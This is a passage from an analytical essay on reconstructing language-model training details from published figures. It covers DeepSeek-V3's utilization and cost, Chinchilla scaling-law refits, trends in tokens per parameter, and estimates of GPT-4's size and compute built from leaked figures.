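The table with these measurements would have revealed more if DeepSeek had kept other details private. The two ways of counting attention correspond to speeds of 385 and 432 trillion FLOP per second. The difference of 47 trillion is the unused half of the attention grid. The used half accounts for the same amount, so subtracting 47 trillion from 385 trillion leaves 338 trillion for the parameters. Dividing that by 1,542 tokens per second and by 6 gives 36.5 billion active parameters, within 2 percent of the published 37 billion. The table also lists 19.926 seconds per training step, which is enough to work out the batch size, a part of the training recipe. At the reported daily token count, each step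 processed 62.9 million tokens, or 15,360 sequences at the context length of 4,096 tokens.

Dividing 2.664 million GPU-hours by 2,048 chips gives a run of 1,301 hours, or 54 days (the match with Meta's 54-day snapshot is a coincidence). DeepSeek said only that it took "less than two months." Dividing 14.8 trillion tokens by the daily rate also gives 54 days, a closer match than a real run with interruptions would be likely to produce. DeepSeek reported 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, and 180,000 × 14.8 is exactly 2.664 million. The total therefore looks like a processing rate multiplied by a token count, with no allowance for downtime, so the run probably took somewhat longer than 54 days. If so, the 35 percent utilization figure covers only the time DeepSeek's chips were working, whereas the nearly identical figure for Llama probably includes idle time.

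### A comparison from 2026

In November 2026, the US company Reflection released Beam, a mixture-of-experts model with 501.3 billion total and 23.4 billion active parameters. Reflection reports in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that it pretrained the model on 23.8 trillion tokens in 21.9 days with 6,144 GPUs, each with a BF16 peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP per second. The training compute is 3.34 × 10^24 FLOP, almost the same as for DeepSeek-V3, and the calculated utilization is 12.8 percent.

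| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 37 billion | 23.4 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion | 23.8 trillion |
| GPU-hours | 30.84 million | 2.664 million | 3.23 million |
| Calculated utilization, BF16 peak | 34.5% | 34.6% | 12.8% |
| Developer's figure while running | 38–43% | 38.9% or 43.7% | 18–21% |
| Tokens an outsider would infer at 40% | 18.1 trillion | 17.1 trillion | 74.5 trillion |

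Reflection's own figures explain the low result. Utilization was 21 percent at full speed but averaged 18 percent because the chips took a while to regain speed after each restart. Only 77 percent of the elapsed time went into training steps that Reflection kept, and multiplying 18 percent by 77 percent gives 13.9 percent. Excluding 1.7 days when the cluster was doing other work also raises the calculated figure to 13.9 percent, although Reflection describes the 77 percent as covering the full 21.9 days. The job recovered from failures 103 times, typically losing about an hour each time.

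The last row of the table shows token estimates based on the usual assumption of 40 percent utilization. The estimates for the two 2024 models are about 16 percent too high, which would be a good result for a total that a developer had withheld. The estimate for Beam is slightly more than three times the true number, so it falls just outside the factor of 3 that Epoch AI's "Confident" grade allows. One miss doesn't discredit a 90 percent interval, but the usual range of 30 to 50 percent utilization is clearly too narrow for new mixture-of-experts models.

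The historical trend would not have helped, because Epoch AI found that utilization had been rising by a factor of about 1.1 a year, which would have led an outsider to guess higher for a 2026 model. The number format also matters a lot. An outsider who knew that DeepSeek-V3 was trained in FP8 and assumed 40 percent of the FP8 peak would have inferred 34 trillion tokens, more than twice the real number.

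### The 5.6 million dollar dispute

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Of those hours, 119,000 went to extending the context, 5,000 to post-training, and the rest to pretraining. Few people questioned the figure until January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and many accused the company of understating its costs.

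Epoch AI tested the accusation with the same arithmetic. Pretraining needed 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take 0.92 million chip-hours at the constant BF16 peak, or 0.46 million at the FP8 peak. DeepSeek reported between three and six times these minimums, so its figure is physically possible and not especially low. If the company had hidden nine-tenths of its pretraining hours, its utilization would have been 3.5 percent of the BF16 peak, which is hard to believe of engineers who had written their own communication software. Epoch AI found no evidence of underreporting and was more puzzled by why the run had cost so much.

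This tests fairly well whether the hours fit the other figures, but it can't establish that those figures are true. Anyone can check the parameter count by downloading the model. Epoch AI multiplied the dimensions in the model's configuration file and found about 650 billion parameters in the experts alone, consistent with the total of 671 billion. Nobody outside DeepSeek can check the number of training tokens in the same way. If the company had used twice as many tokens and twice as many hours, utilization would be the same and the test would still pass. Epoch AI answered that 14.8 trillion tokens is in line with other models of this scale, which is a reasonable judgment but one based on experience.

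The price is also an assumption. The Next Platform said it had no idea whether $2 an hour was the going rate in China. At $3, the same run would cost $8.4 million.

Much of the argument was about what the figure covers. DeepSeek had said that it excluded earlier research and ablation experiments (trial runs that change one component to measure its effect). It also excludes salaries and hardware purchases. Cottier and colleagues estimated that development takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run, which would come to $6.7 million to $22 million at DeepSeek's assumed price, though that range came from other developers' models.

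SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, which it shared with the investment firm High-Flyer, and put total server spending at about $1.6 billion. Both estimates are compatible with the $5.576 million figure for V3, which is the rental value of one successful run. A fleet of 50,000 chips with the H800's computing power would supply that run's 2.788 million GPU-hours in about 56 hours. The $5.576 million figure was misleading mainly when people read it as the cost of building a company that could carry out such a run.

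### What a rival learns from a utilization figure

A rival that learns Meta's utilization can use it as a target. If the rival gets 20 percent from a similar model on similar chips, it knows that a better setup exists and that it is paying about twice as much as necessary. For a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, raising overall utilization from 34.5 to 35.5 percent would save about 870,000 GPU-hours, or $1.7 million at $2 per GPU-hour. But a rival could have set a target without Meta's figures, since Nvidia publishes instructions for measuring the speed and utilization of the same model on its chips.

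The rival cannot work out how to reach the target from this figure alone, because very different designs can produce almost the same speed. The calculated speeds for the Meta and DeepSeek runs are 341 and 343 trillion FLOP per second per chip. Meta split individual matrices across 8 chips, divided the layers into 16 groups, and had 128 sets of chips work on different text at the same time, which accounts for all 16,384 chips (8 × 16 × 128). DeepSeek also used 16 groups of layers, but it spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers and avoided splitting matrices during training because the H800's connections were too slow.

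DeepSeek's design created a communication problem that a utilization figure doesn't show. Each token has to travel to the chips that hold its eight selected experts, and the results have to travel back. Epoch AI estimated that the outward trips in the forward pass alone would take 11 days if all the data went over the network between servers. Adding the return trips and the backward pass could make the total longer than the entire training run.

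The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes how DeepSeek's engineers dealt with this. They designed a schedule, DualPipe, that feeds batches into the layers from both ends and moves data for one batch while the chip computes another. They limited each token to experts on at most four servers. They also wrote their own communication kernels, which are low-level programs that run on the chip, and set aside 20 of each chip's processing units for them.

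*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how Meta's engineers handled a different set of problems. They modified Nvidia's communication library for a network with longer delays, split the traffic between each pair of chips into 16 streams to avoid congestion, and removed a layer from the first and last groups to balance the load. Both companies had to explain their choices in words and diagrams, because readers could not have worked them out from parameters, tokens and chip-hours.

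A breakdown of step time is more useful than a single utilization percentage. Zhao and colleagues report that chips spent 2.06 of the 19.9 seconds in each step waiting for work from other groups of layers. A rival with the same overall utilization but twice as much waiting would know which part of its system to examine first.

Software can also help a rival work out part of the answer. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) presents a tool that takes a model's architecture and a number of chips, lists the feasible ways to divide the work, and predicts the utilization and memory use of each. Meta built a similar tool for its own planning. A rival could compare the tool's predictions with a published utilization figure. If the best layout was predicted to reach 30 percent and Meta had reported 41 percent for the same model and chips, the rival would know that something was missing.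 The missing piece might be a better schedule or a faster kernel, and the rival's engineers would still have to work out which and then build it.

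## Chinchilla: what parameter and token counts reveal together

A developer with a given compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more training text. The tokens-per-parameter ratio reflects that choice, and an outsider can calculate it from two published totals. The ratio seems closer to a training recipe than utilization does, because developers run expensive experiments to choose it.

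In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. For ten times the compute, they recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times as much text. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or about 1.7 tokens per parameter.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind concluded instead that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They based this on over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a collection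 of exam questions, and Gopher scored 60.0 percent.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues traced the disagreement between the two studies to how Kaplan's team counted the last layer's compute, how long it warmed up the optimizer, and whether it tuned the optimizer for each model size. Warmup and optimizer tuning are part of the training recipe, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters depends on choices that can't be inferred from the ratio.

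### The loss formula

Hoffmann and colleagues modeled pretraining loss as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is parameters and D is training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. The second term is the penalty for a finite model and the third is the penalty for finite text. Researchers find the five coefficients E, A, α, B and β by fitting the formula to the results of many training runs.

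A fixed compute budget ties N and D together, since C = 6ND. Making the model 1 percent larger means using about 1 percent less text. That shrinks the second term by about α percent and increases the third by about β percent. At the best split the two changes cancel:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Substituting D = C/6N gives the best model size for any budget:

N = G × (C/6)^a, with a = β/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β))

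The best token count grows as compute to the power 1 − a. If α and β are equal, a is 0.5, so the best parameter and token counts both grow with the square root of compute, and their ratio is the same at every scale.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes on different amounts of text. The results gave 20.2 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and 21.2 trillion for one with 1 trillion, which is the source of the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and found the model size with the lowest loss for each. Third, they fitted the formula. The three estimates of a were similar, at 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, but at Gopher's budget the fitted formula recommended 40 billion parameters, which leaves enough compute for 2.4 trillion tokens, or 60 per parameter.

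### Recovering the runs from a chart

The Chinchilla paper printed its fitted coefficients but not the results of individual runs. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 245 runs from a chart in that paper, which had a dot for each run. The chart was a vector graphic, so its file stored the coordinates and color of every dot. A dot's position gave the model size N and the training compute, and its color gave the loss. Dividing compute by 6N gave the number of training tokens. The color scale had 256 shades, which limited the precision of each loss to about 0.01.

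They left out five runs with unusually high losses, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and refitted the formula to the other 240:

| | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| a | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Best tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

The refit agrees with the first two methods and with the ratio DeepMind actually used for Chinchilla. The original fit agrees with neither.

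The paper's text gives β as 0.28. Besiroglu and colleagues found the more precise 0.2849 in comments the DeepMind team had left in the paper's public source files. Rounding β inflates the third term of the formula by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens and caused most of the poor fit to the recovered runs. The unrounded coefficients still fit significantly worse than the new ones.

The original paper also gave an 80 percent confidence interval for a of 0.454 to 0.455. From the recovered runs, Besiroglu and colleagues got an interval about 50 times wider, and they calculated that one as narrow as DeepMind's would take roughly 600,000 training runs. One of the original paper's lead authors then explained that the team had averaged the fitting errors over the runs instead of adding them up. This mistake made the fitting program stop before it reached the best values, and it also made the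 intervals too narrow.

So a reader with the chart could correct a result published with the full data. This would have been much harder with an ordinary image file, and Shape of Code's *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a blog post that repeated the extraction from the original PDF, attributes the success to the vector format. The post first reported that the model sizes were about 10 percent off. Its author had read a dashed line as 40 billion parameters, but a neighboring chart placed it at 39.55 billion. Extending that 1 percent error along a logarithmic axis produced the 10 percent error. Even with the wrong sizes, α moved only from 0.35 to 0.33 and β stayed at 0.37.

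Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found another discrepancy in a table in the Chinchilla paper that lists the dimensions and parameter counts of 50 models. They calculated the counts from the dimensions using a standard formula, and none of the 50 matched the listed counts. The largest gap was 15.2 percent. The best ratio of tokens to parameters stayed near 20 whichever counts they used.

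Outsiders have since done the same with Meta's charts. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) extracted the scaling experiments from a figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* and applied Meta's method, the second of the three in the Chinchilla paper. They got a token exponent of 0.5368, matching the 0.537 Meta had reported. Meta's scaling law gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens for its largest model, or 41 tokens per parameter. When Czech and colleagues fitted the loss formula directly to the same runs, their results showed that Meta's method had overestimated the best token count by about 60 percent. Correcting for that at the same compute gives about 17 tokens per parameter. Much of the error came from experiments that were not centered on the best model size, and the two methods nearly agreed after they removed the affected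 runs.

Even a complete set of runs doesn't determine how the scaling law behaves at larger scales. The refitted Chinchilla coefficients are compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for runs above 10^26 FLOP. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four sets of runs, including those extracted from the Chinchilla and Llama 3 papers, and searched each for alternative coefficients that fit at least as well as the standard procedure's. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest run's compute, the alternatives differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. Part of that spread arises because the standard procedure stops short of the best fit, but in an artificial example two nearly optimal fits still differed 75-fold.

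The formula may also be too simple. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reused the 245 recovered Chinchilla runs and found that more flexible curves predicted the losses better, though they gave much the same split between parameters and tokens.

### From compute to model size

The ratio is useful for reconstruction because it can replace a missing total. Call it r, so that D = rN. Then C = 6rN², and

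N = √(C/6r)

An outsider who knows the compute and assumes a ratio of tokens to parameters can calculate both the model size and the token count. Suppose Meta had published only the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B. With the Chinchilla ratio of 20, dividing the compute by 120 and taking the square root gives 563 billion parameters, and 20 times that is 11.3 trillion tokens. A ratio of 80 gives 281 billion parameters, and the true value of 405 billion lies between the two estimates. A fourfold change in either the assumed ratio or the compute changes the estimated model size only twofold.

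The square root helps less when the assumed ratio is off by a factor of 20 or 100. For DeepSeek-V3, a ratio of 20 gives 166 billion parameters, which is 4.5 times the active count and a quarter of the total. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 it gives 77 billion. Developers have moved a long way from 20:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
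|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 1,875 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 400 |
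| Trinity Large (2026) | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 43 | 1,308 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 113 | 2,462 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 21 | 673 |

The 2026 figures come from *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describe open-weight mixture-of-experts models from a US company and a Chinese company. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the ratio of training data to active parameters in open-weight models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that recent models used about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

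DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have almost the same ratio of training tokens to total parameters as Chinchilla, but this is a coincidence. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their rule to dense models, so it does not specify whether to use total or active parameters for a mixture-of-experts model. In N = √(C/6r), N is the active parameter count, as it is in 6ND.

An assumed ratio of 1,000 works much better for the four mixture-of-experts models in the table. It gives 23 billion active parameters for DeepSeek-V3, 15 billion for Trinity Large, 20 billion for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 40 billion for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all within a factor of 1.6 of the actual count. This is hindsight, since the 1,000 comes from the same four models. The method also doesn't estimate total parameters.

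### Why developers train past the compute-optimal point

The Chinchilla rule minimizes the loss for a given amount of training compute and ignores the cost of running the finished model. That cost grows with every user request. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added it to the calculation. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token and serving takes 2, so for a model that will process T tokens in use,

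lifetime compute = 6ND + 2NT

A smaller model needs more training text to reach the same loss, but it uses less compute for each token it serves. Sardana and colleagues considered a developer that wants the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens. The developer could save 28 percent of the total compute for training and serving by training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text.

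Estimates based on the original Chinchilla coefficients understate the benefit of using a smaller model in this case. With the refitted coefficients, the smaller model needs about 1.7 trillion training tokens to match the larger one. Training compute rises from 1.0 × 10^23 to 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, but serving compute falls from 6.0 × 10^23 to 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, so total compute falls by about 41 percent.

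This only works if small models keep improving as they train on more tokens. To test that, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. The smallest model's loss was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the loss of larger models was still falling at 1,000, the highest ratio tried for them. Loss fell more slowly than predicted by a formula fitted only to runs with ordinary ratios.

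Meta described its largest Llama 3 model as roughly compute-optimal. It wrote in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* that it trained the smaller ones "for much longer than is compute-optimal" because they then perform better for the same serving budget. The online tutorial *Scaling laws* calculates that the 8-billion-parameter model used about 94 times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters.

An outsider can try to run this reasoning backward and infer expected use from a ratio. If a developer chose N and D to minimize lifetime compute, then

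T = 3D × [(αA/N^α) ÷ (βB/D^β) − 1]

At the Chinchilla optimum, the two fractions are equal and T is zero. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the refitted coefficients give about 190 trillion served tokens and the original ones give about 87 trillion. For Llama 3.1 405B, the refitted coefficients give 16 trillion, while the original ones give a negative number because they imply that Meta trained the model on less text than the optimum.

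These figures are useful for comparison at most. A high ratio of tokens to parameters is decent evidence that the developer expected heavy use or wanted a model that runs on modest hardware. But the figures depend on coefficients fitted to DeepMind's text and models, and they assume that a FLOP costs the same in training and in serving. Open-weight developers also don't pay for most of the use of their models, because other people run them on their own machines.

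### What one ratio leaves open

The argument that the ratio gives away a recipe has some merit, because a rival can copy for free what the developer spent millions of dollars on experiments to find. In 2022, a rival still training at GPT-3's ratio would have gained a lot from learning Chinchilla's two totals, even without the paper, because it would have found out that everyone had been using far too little text. But a rival can only gain from that discovery once.

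Today a single ratio is much harder to interpret. The scaling law for the best split has two unknowns, a and G, but one pair of parameter and token totals gives only one equation. That equation holds only if the developer aimed for the compute-optimal point, and the table suggests that few now do. A ratio of 400 tokens per parameter could mean that 400 is compute-optimal under the developer's scaling law, or that the optimum is 100 and the developer trained past it because it expected heavy use.

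The best ratio also depends on things the totals don't show. Besiroglu and colleagues cite research from DeepSeek that found a lower ratio to be best for higher-quality text. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) found a higher best ratio for transformers than for xLSTM, an alternative architecture. It also found that the best ratio fell as models grew, whereas Chinchilla's stayed roughly constant. The ratio also doesn't show how much of the text was repeated. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models overfit more to repeated data than dense models do.

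Sometimes the ratio of tokens to parameters depends mostly on the time and hardware available. According to *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), the model's developers had 480 Nvidia B200 chips, three months and a target of 20 trillion tokens. They calculated that a model with about 100 billion total parameters and 10 billion active ones would fit those limits, and settled on 12 billion active. The plan works out to about 1,700 tokens per active parameter, and a developer with more chips would have no reason to copy it.

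Copying a ratio can also reproduce a mistake. Llama 3.1 405B used 39 tokens per parameter, which was more than twice the best value for Meta's own experiments, according to Czech and colleagues' analysis. A rival that copied the ratio would also still have to assemble the training text. The Decoder noted that DeepSeek gave token totals for DeepSeek-V4 but named no specific datasets.

### Several models from one family

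Models from the same developer usually share an architecture and much of their training data, so comparing them rules out some of these explanations. If a developer trained two models of different sizes compute-optimally, their parameter and token counts would give both a and G, and an outsider could extend the law to larger compute budgets.

The parameter and token counts of published model families rarely reveal a scaling law. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 3.9 times the pretraining compute of DeepSeek-V4-Flash by the 6ND formula, but only 3 percent more tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule, the token count would have roughly doubled. If this pair reflected a scaling law, extra compute should go almost entirely into parameters. More likely, DeepSeek prepared one large body of text and used nearly all of it for both models. OpenAI did much the same with GPT-3. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*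 (2022) lists eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on 300 billion tokens.

Publishing each model's loss would reveal more, but a family like GPT-3's would still show only how loss depends on model size. When every model is trained on the same number of tokens, the term B/D^β is the same for all of them, so an outsider can estimate A and α from the differences in loss, but not B or β. Estimating all five coefficients takes at least five runs that vary both size and tokens, and in practice many more. After fitting 240 runs, Besiroglu and colleagues still had a standard error of 1,293 on their estimate of 2,085 for B.

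Developers run such experiments before a large training run. A rival would learn far more from the results than from the final ratio, because the results show how loss responds to each choice on that developer's text. A rival with different text would still need to run its own experiments. When Sardana and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula to their 47 models, they got 0.18 for α and 0.24 for β, compared with 0.34 and 0.28 in the original paper.

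## GPT-4: estimates for a model without published figures

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, outsiders had no totals to put into the equations. The figures people now quote for its size and training come from unnamed sources, calculation, or both, and it is often hard to tell which.

### What OpenAI withheld and what its chart showed

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a Transformer trained to predict the next token on public and licensed data, then fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback. It omits the model's size, the hardware, the training compute, and details of how the dataset was built and the model was trained. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models, but did not say which reason applied to which omission. It planned to share more details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns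 against the scientific value of openness.

The report does contain a chart of loss against training compute. Shortly after the main run started, OpenAI's researchers predicted its final loss from much smaller models, the largest of which had used one ten-thousandth of the compute. They fitted the formula

L = aC^b + c

where C is compute and c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The exponent b is negative and determines how fast the rest of the loss shrinks. The prediction was accurate. On the chart, OpenAI drew compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so that GPT-4 was at 1.

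Dividing every value of C by the same unknown number changes a but not b or c. Anyone who measured the positions of the dots could therefore estimate how quickly OpenAI's loss fell with compute and where it would level off. But the chart would have looked the same whether GPT-4 had taken 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP, and it didn't show how OpenAI had divided the compute between parameters and tokens. The losses were also hard to compare with anyone else's, because OpenAI measured them on its internal codebase.

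A rival could still learn from the chart that very small runs can forecast the loss of a very large one. A second chart showed that models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute could be used to forecast its performance on a set of programming problems.

A single absolute figure would set the scale of the chart's whole compute axis. If GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, as Epoch AI estimates, the largest model in the loss forecast took 2.1 × 10^21 FLOP, about 150 times less than GPT-3. Calculating the size of OpenAI's forecasting experiments requires both the chart and the estimate.

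### The leak of July 2023

People began guessing at GPT-4's design before its release. In January 2023, *The AI Brick Wall* (Patel, 2023) discussed the rising cost of training dense models and which techniques GPT-4 would use to get around it. In June, George Hotz, the founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, said that GPT-4 consisted of eight experts with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) quotes a reply from Soumith Chintala, a founder of the AI software library PyTorch, who said he might have heard the same and guessed that such information was "passed around."

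On July 10, SemiAnalysis published a much more detailed account for paying subscribers, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023). Patel and Wong wrote that they had gathered their information "from many sources." By the next day, the details were on Twitter and the text-sharing site Pastebin. The Decoder summarized the architecture and the cost, and Klu's *Everything We Know About GPT-4*, a software vendor's blog post, repeats the hardware figures. Copies of the leaked text also gave the number of active parameters and the utilization.

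| Quantity | Leaked figure |
|---|---|
| Total parameters | about 1.8 trillion |
| Experts | 16, with about 111 billion parameters each; two used per token |
| Active parameters | about 280 billion |
| Training tokens | about 13 trillion |
| Chips | about 25,000 Nvidia A100s |
| Length of the run | 90 to 100 days |
| Utilization | 32 to 36 percent |
| Training cost | about $63 million |

The parameter counts are consistent with each other. Two experts hold 222 billion parameters, so a total of 280 billion active parameters would leave about 58 billion that every token uses. Adding those 58 billion to the parameters in all 16 experts gives 1.83 trillion.

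### Running both equations

Counting operations from the active parameters and the tokens gives

6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion = 2.18 × 10^25 FLOP

For the hardware equation, take the middle of each range, 95 days and 34 percent. An A100 has a peak of 312 × 10^12 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, and 95 days is 8.21 million seconds, so

25,000 × 8.21 million × 312 × 10^12 × 0.34 = 2.18 × 10^25 FLOP

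The two results agree to within 1 percent. Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP includes GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25, which Epoch calculated from the hardware and the length of the run.

The three matching numbers would be strong confirmation if one source had known the token count, another had read the utilization from OpenAI's logs, and Epoch AI had obtained the hardware details separately. But they would also match if someone had calculated one of them from the others.

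### How much the agreement proves

The leaked utilization range appears to have been calculated from the length of the run. At full speed, 25,000 A100s would perform 6.07 × 10^25 operations in 90 days and 6.74 × 10^25 in 100 days. Dividing 2.18 × 10^25 by those totals gives 36.0 percent and 32.4 percent, which round to the ends of the leaked range. If someone had measured utilization separately, there would be no reason to expect its range to match the uncertainty in the run's length so closely.

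The figures also match more closely than real measurements usually do. For Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, the calculated utilization was roughly a tenth or more below the developers' own figures. The GPT-4 figures have no such gap, as we'd expect if the writer used the same two equations as the reader.

The $63 million cost adds no independent evidence either, because it appears to have been calculated from the computing time. The run took between 54 million and 60 million GPU-hours, which puts the cost at $1.05 to $1.17 per GPU-hour, close to a round $1. According to The Decoder, the cost takes into account the computing power and training time, which also suggests that it was calculated.

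If utilization and cost were calculated from other figures, the independent figures may have been the active parameters, tokens, chips and days. Those four imply a plausible utilization, but this is a loose test. With 280 billion active parameters and a 95-day run, any token count from about 11 trillion to 19 trillion would put utilization in the usual range of 30 to 50 percent. The agreement shows that the leaked figures could all be true together, and rules out large errors in one of them if the others are right.

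Agreement between the sources is also weak evidence. The Decoder wrote that the SemiAnalysis details confirmed most of what Hotz and others had shared. Hotz's eight experts of 220 billion parameters and SemiAnalysis' 16 of 111 billion give nearly the same total. But 220 billion is also about the combined size of the two experts that process each token in the SemiAnalysis version, so Hotz may have heard a garbled account of the same design. If engineers were passing the information around, as Chintala guessed, both versions could come from one person.

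Epoch AI's estimate has the same weakness. Epoch AI says in its documentation that it relied on secondhand reports of the hardware and training duration, and it uses GPT-4 as its example of a "Speculative" estimate. Its list of large models uses the somewhat milder label "Low-precision."

The "Speculative" grade allows for an error of a factor of 31 in either direction, which is probably too cautious for the compute figure. The bottom of the range, 6.8 × 10^23 FLOP, is only about twice GPT-3's compute. The top, 6.5 × 10^26, would have taken 25,000 A100s more than seven years at 34 percent utilization. OpenAI could have had a different number of chips, but not 30 times as many. An error of a factor of two is much more plausible, and the matching figures don't rule it out.

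### What only the leak supplied

Without any leak, an outsider in March 2023 could not have started the calculation. Suppose the only leaked facts had been the chips and a run of 95 days. Assuming 40 percent utilization gives a decent compute estimate of 2.56 × 10^25 FLOP, 17 percent above the figure from the full leak. Also assuming the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives a poor estimate of the split between parameters and tokens. It yields 462 billion active parameters, 65 percent above the leaked count, and 9.2 trillion tokens, 29 percent below the leaked count.

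Neither equation includes the total parameter count, but with a leaked count, they can show that the model doesn't use all its parameters for each token. Putting 1.8 trillion parameters and 13 trillion tokens into 6ND gives 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, more than twice what the chips could have done at full speed. Patel and Wong also started from a leaked size and reached the same conclusion from the speed at which OpenAI served the model to users.

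The equations can't determine the number of experts, which is a design choice. If GPT-4 had used two of the eight experts Hotz described for each token, it would have had at least 440 billion active parameters, and utilization would have been at least 51 to 57 percent. If it had used one, the minimum utilization would have been 25 to 28 percent. The first range is high for a large run and the second is low, but both are possible. Outsiders knew of the design with sixteen experts, two of them active, only because somebody told them.

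According to copies of the leaked text, GPT-4's 13 trillion training tokens included two passes over ordinary text and four over code. The distinct data would then be between 3.3 trillion and 6.5 trillion tokens, depending on how much was code.

The leak also described 120 layers, an arrangement of 128 GPUs for serving the model, and a batch size that Klu says eventually reached 60 million tokens. These details are closer to a training recipe than any total, but nobody can check them by arithmetic, and some look doubtful. For example, The Decoder's summary names RefinedWeb, a filtered collection of web pages, as part of the training data. RefinedWeb came out in June 2023, months after GPT-4's release, so that item was probably a guess or shorthand for similar data.

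Patel and Wong argued that OpenAI kept the architecture secret because others could replicate it, not because of any existential risk. Their list of what they gathered runs from the layer count to the methods for dividing work among chips, but doesn't mention optimizer settings. A competitor with the full article would have known which design to try, but would still have had to find settings that made it train well.

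### Later statements and reuse

OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed or corrected any of these figures. The closest thing to a confirmation came in March 2024, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told an audience that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters and had required several trillion training tokens, according to AIwire's *The Generative AI Future Is Now, Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2024).

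Huang may have had inside knowledge, or he may have used the leak, which had been public for eight months. ZDNET's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unveils next-gen 'Blackwell' chip family at GTC* reports a compute figure from the same speech, 3 × 10^25 FLOP, for a model with trillions of parameters that the article doesn't name. If that model was GPT-4, the figure is 37 percent above the result from the leak. Dividing it by 6 and by 280 billion active parameters gives 18 trillion tokens, while using all 1.8 trillion parameters gives 2.8 trillion. The second result fits "several trillion" better, so Huang may have been giving a rough illustration that treated the model as dense.

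A comparison by the startup Inflection AI provides another rough check. Epoch AI records that Inflection trained Inflection-2.5 with 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, and the earlier Inflection-2 with 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. If Inflection-2.5 took at least as much compute as Inflection-2, GPT-4 took at least 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is reasonably close to the other estimates, but Inflection may have calculated its 40 percent from the leaked figures.

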